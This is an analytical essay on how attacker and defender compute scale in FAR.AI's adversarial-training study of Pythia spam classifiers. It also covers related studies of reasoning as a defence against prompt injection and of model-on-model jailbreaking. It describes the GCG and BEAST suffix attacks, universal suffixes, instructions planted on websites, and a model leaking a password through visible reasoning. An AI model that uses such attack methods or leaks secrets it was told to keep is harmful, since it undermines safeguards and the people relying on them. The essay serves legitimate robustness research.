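At every model size in the study, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their compute. Howe and colleagues base this on a plot of nine sizes of Pythia model, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on the Spam task. The horizontal axis shows the compute spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the compute an attacker then needs per email for GCG to succeed 2% of the time. Both are shares of pretraining compute, on log scales.

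Each model size has its own curve, and each point comes from a copy of the model saved after a round of adversarial training. The team attacked each copy with GCG and recorded the success rate after each iteration. The rate is rarely exactly 2%, so they interpolated. If an attack succeeds 1.5% of the time after six iterations and 2.5% after seven, the estimate is 6.5 iterations, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ of pretraining compute for a 200-token email.

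Let *D* be the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* the attack compute needed for 2% success. A straight line with slope *s* on these axes means that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

Doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2^*s*. If *s* is 1, the attacker also needs twice as much compute, so the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double. If *s* is below 1, the attacker needs less than twice as much, so the success rate rises when both sides double. All the slopes were below 1. Howe and colleagues show this with dashed reference lines of slope 1 but don't report the slopes as numbers.

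If *s* = 0.5, for example, doubling the defense compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. To double what the attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much compute. After both sides double their compute ten times, each is using about 1,000 times its original amount, and the attacker has 32 times what it needs for a 2% success rate.

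How much that surplus helps the attacker depends on how fast the odds of success rise with attack compute. If the odds rise with the square root of compute, a 32-fold surplus multiplies them by only about 5.7, which raises the success rate from 2% to about 10%.

The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker moved the adversarial string 90% of the way through the input or switched to BEAST. Part of each extra round of training then protects against suffixes that the attacker no longer uses.

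### Why defense might still win in the long run

Each slope describes a model of fixed size, but developers keep building larger ones. Howe and colleagues argue that the long-run outcome depends on whether the curves keep moving up and to the left as models grow. Upward movement means that the attacker needs more compute against the same amount of defense, and leftward movement means that the defender needs less compute to make an attack equally hard. If the shift continues, they expect that attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

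This can happen even if every individual slope is below 1. Suppose the defender always uses the same share of pretraining compute for adversarial training, and each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the attacker's compute, as a share of pretraining compute, by *g*. For Pythia, pretraining compute also rises tenfold, so the defender uses 10 times as many FLOPs and the attacker needs 10*g* times as many. If *g* is above 1, the attacker's compute grows faster than the defender's. If *g* is exactly 1, they grow at the same rate and the gap never closes.

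In the February 2025 version of the plot by Howe and colleagues, the labels run from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² for adversarial training and from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ for an attack on one email, so the defender uses very roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one attack. If *g*, the factor by which this gap shrinks with each tenfold increase in model size, were 2, closing the gap would take about 13 such increases. If *g* were 10, it would take four, which would turn a 6.7-billion-parameter model into one with 67 trillion. The paper gives no estimate of *g*, so what it calls "in the long run" could be a very long time away.

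There is also little data on the large models, which matter most for the projection. The plot leaves out the 11.6-billion-parameter model. The models with 2.6 and 6.7 billion parameters had only five rounds of adversarial training, so each run has at most five points. Those rounds used about 0.1% of pretraining compute, compared with about 1% for the smallest model's 60 rounds. The curves for large models therefore cover only the left part of the plot, and nobody knows whether they keep rising at the same rate further right.

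The 2% threshold makes each point noisy. The team tested on 500 emails, so 2% is about ten successful attacks. With ten successes in 495 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.1% to 3.7%. Those ten emails are also the easiest to attack, so the plot shows little about the rest. If 128 iterations of GCG never reach 2%, the interpolation gives no value and that copy of the model drops out. Losing the most robust copies could make a slope look flatter than it is.

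It is also unclear why larger models have higher curves. Howe and colleagues write that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow, but in their results, large models only kept their initial lead. If the higher curves mostly reflect that lead, the projection depends on larger models also being more robust before adversarial training, which they weren't reliably.

Even if the trend among Pythia models is real, it might differ in other model families. If developers train larger models on more text, the same number of attack iterations uses a smaller share of pretraining compute, and *g* falls.

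### The defender pays once, the attacker pays per email

The slopes describe how compute requirements change, but a defender also needs to know how large they are now. When the defender uses 10,000 times as much compute as a single attack requires, an attacker with the same total compute could attack 10,000 emails and get about 200 past the filter. Because the slopes are below 1, that multiple grows as training continues, which makes the defender's position worse.

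Pretraining the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. A data-center chip running at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second would take about four seconds to run an attack that uses 10⁻⁷ of that compute, and about 11 hours to run adversarial training that uses 10⁻³ of it.

Much of this difference comes from the training method. The defender runs 200 long GCG attacks in every round, while an attack at 10⁻⁷ takes only three or four iterations, so defense was bound to use far more compute.

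But the defender uses this compute only once per model, and the protection covers every email that the model later reads, while the attacker needs more compute for each new email. After more than about 10,000 attempts, attackers have used more compute in total than the defender, and a widely used spam filter would see far more attempts than that. A ratio of 10,000 may therefore be quite practical for a large developer.

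The defender could lose that advantage for two reasons. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each email, which makes the attack very strong, but an attacker can also search for one suffix that works on many inputs. The compute needed per email then falls towards zero. The defender may also have to spend compute again on every new model and every new type of attack.

The ratio also depends heavily on the success rate the attacker needs. A spammer who only needs some emails to get through can settle for 2%, but an attacker who needs a particular email to get through may want at least even odds, which means multiplying the odds of success by 49. If the odds rise with the square root of attack compute, that takes 49², or about 2,400, times as much compute, and the compute used for one defense would be enough for only about four such attacks. That estimate is very uncertain because it extends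 the trend far beyond 128 iterations, but it shows how much of the attacker's apparent advantage comes from choosing a low threshold.

In the October 2024 version, Howe and colleagues noted that making an attack a hundred times as expensive matters much more if it initially costs $10,000 than if it costs one cent. They also noted a natural upper limit on what an attacker would pay, since at some price the attacker might as well train a model without safeguards. An attack that uses 10⁻⁷ of pretraining compute would cost about one ten-millionth as much as training that model.

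### How the team's view changed

The October 2024 paper described offense and defense as roughly even in some settings, based on the compute an attacker needed to reach a 5% success rate. On IMDB, ten times as much adversarial training raised that compute less than tenfold. On Spam, the increase was about tenfold for smaller models but possibly less for larger ones, so increasing model size seemed, if anything, to reduce the defender's gain from extra training. Howe and colleagues concluded that reliable protection would need further breakthroughs in defense.

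In his talk on October 25 that year, Gleave called the balance "very offense dominated" because defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. However, he told the audience that defenders could double the compute an attacker needs by doubling their adversarial training, which corresponds to a slope of 1. He also thought that scale changed little, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. He nonetheless recommended adversarial training to the leading developers, who have far more compute than FAR.AI.

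By February 2025, Howe and colleagues found that every slope was below 1, which favors attackers, but they now argued that larger models could eventually give defenders the advantage. The ICML version kept both claims. It's hard to say why the Spam slopes no longer looked even between attackers and defenders, because the threshold had fallen from 5% to 2% and the training procedure had changed.

New data contributed less to the optimism about size. The October paper had already reported that, after adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack than smaller ones, even as a share of pretraining compute. The 2025 versions gave this finding more weight and projected it forward.

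Gleave's point about value still applies. Measuring attacks as a share of pretraining compute partly accounts for it, by treating a model trained with ten times the compute as ten times as valuable a target. But the value of breaking into a model could easily grow faster than its training compute. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack is worth much more to some attackers than one that can't, even if it took only twice as much compute to train.

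### Other defenses

The study's projection assumes that the defender relies on adversarial training with GCG, which needs a lot of compute to find examples. Howe and colleagues suggest searching for disturbances to the model's internal activations instead of for tokens. That takes less compute and might also improve the slopes. If it only cut the compute for each round by a factor of 100, the curves would move left and the gap would shrink from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, but the slopes would stay the same.

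Developers can also add separate layers of defense, such as a second model that screens inputs and outputs, but some of these help little. The team tested whether a filter could catch BEAST by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Across 21 examples, the attack raised the maximum perplexity in only two and the average in nine. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary examples that any cutoff would either miss attacks or flag many harmless texts.

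Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The models received no adversarial training for the tasks and no warning about the type of attack. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker controlled a passage the model had been told to ignore. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In another, the model looked up facts on a website where the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED."

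Longer reasoning made most of these attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The main exception was requests for harmful information, where the rules are less clear. An attacking model could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the policy, and more reasoning didn't prevent this. In some tests, more reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that gets the model to reason less.

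These results suggest that reasoning helps a model apply rules it already knows but can't supply a rule that is missing or ambiguous. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports results consistent with this.

Adversarial training uses compute once, but a defender who relies on reasoning uses extra compute on every request, including harmless ones. But the defender doesn't have to predict the attack, and the extra reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too. The study's plot doesn't include the compute used for reasoning, so its slopes can't show whether reasoning favors the defender.

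Defenders seem to benefit from hiding a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see it. For example, a model might refuse to reveal a password in its answer but write it in its reasoning, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to leak it. Companies can hide the reasoning of models they run themselves, but not once they have released the weights.

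Zaremba and colleagues also cite evidence against relying on pretraining alone. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that models with more pretraining compute tended to do worse on jailbreak benchmarks. This correlation mixes the effect of compute with differences in safety training, so it doesn't refute the hope that adversarially trained models become harder to attack as they grow. But it does show that the models people use hadn't followed that trend by 2024.

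### More capable attackers

Attackers can use better models too. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other. Attacks succeeded less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This suggests that a person or model with fixed abilities will find newer models harder to jailbreak.

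But attackers' abilities won't stay fixed, because they can use new models too. The outcome depends on the gap between the model under attack and the best model an attacker can get to help. If a developer releases its strongest model to everyone, that gap could be close to zero.

Some attacks can succeed even when the attacker is less capable than the target overall. GCG can succeed without any understanding of the target's answers, and the programs that beat KataGo were poor Go players. Findings about the capability gap are therefore better evidence about persuasion than about the suffix attacks in the FAR.AI study.

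Gleave has since come to view defenses more favorably. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode about FAR.AI's new AI Security Leaderboard, describes him as "fairly bearish" about defenses against misuse until recently and links the change to the rise of reasoning. The leaderboard compares leading developers' safeguards against misuse. It is much closer to real use than a Pythia spam filter, but it can't test the study's projection. Developers' models differ in size, training and added layers of protection, so a good score doesn't show that growth made a model easier to defend. Testing that would require giving models of several sizes the same defenses and measuring how much effort it takes to break each one.
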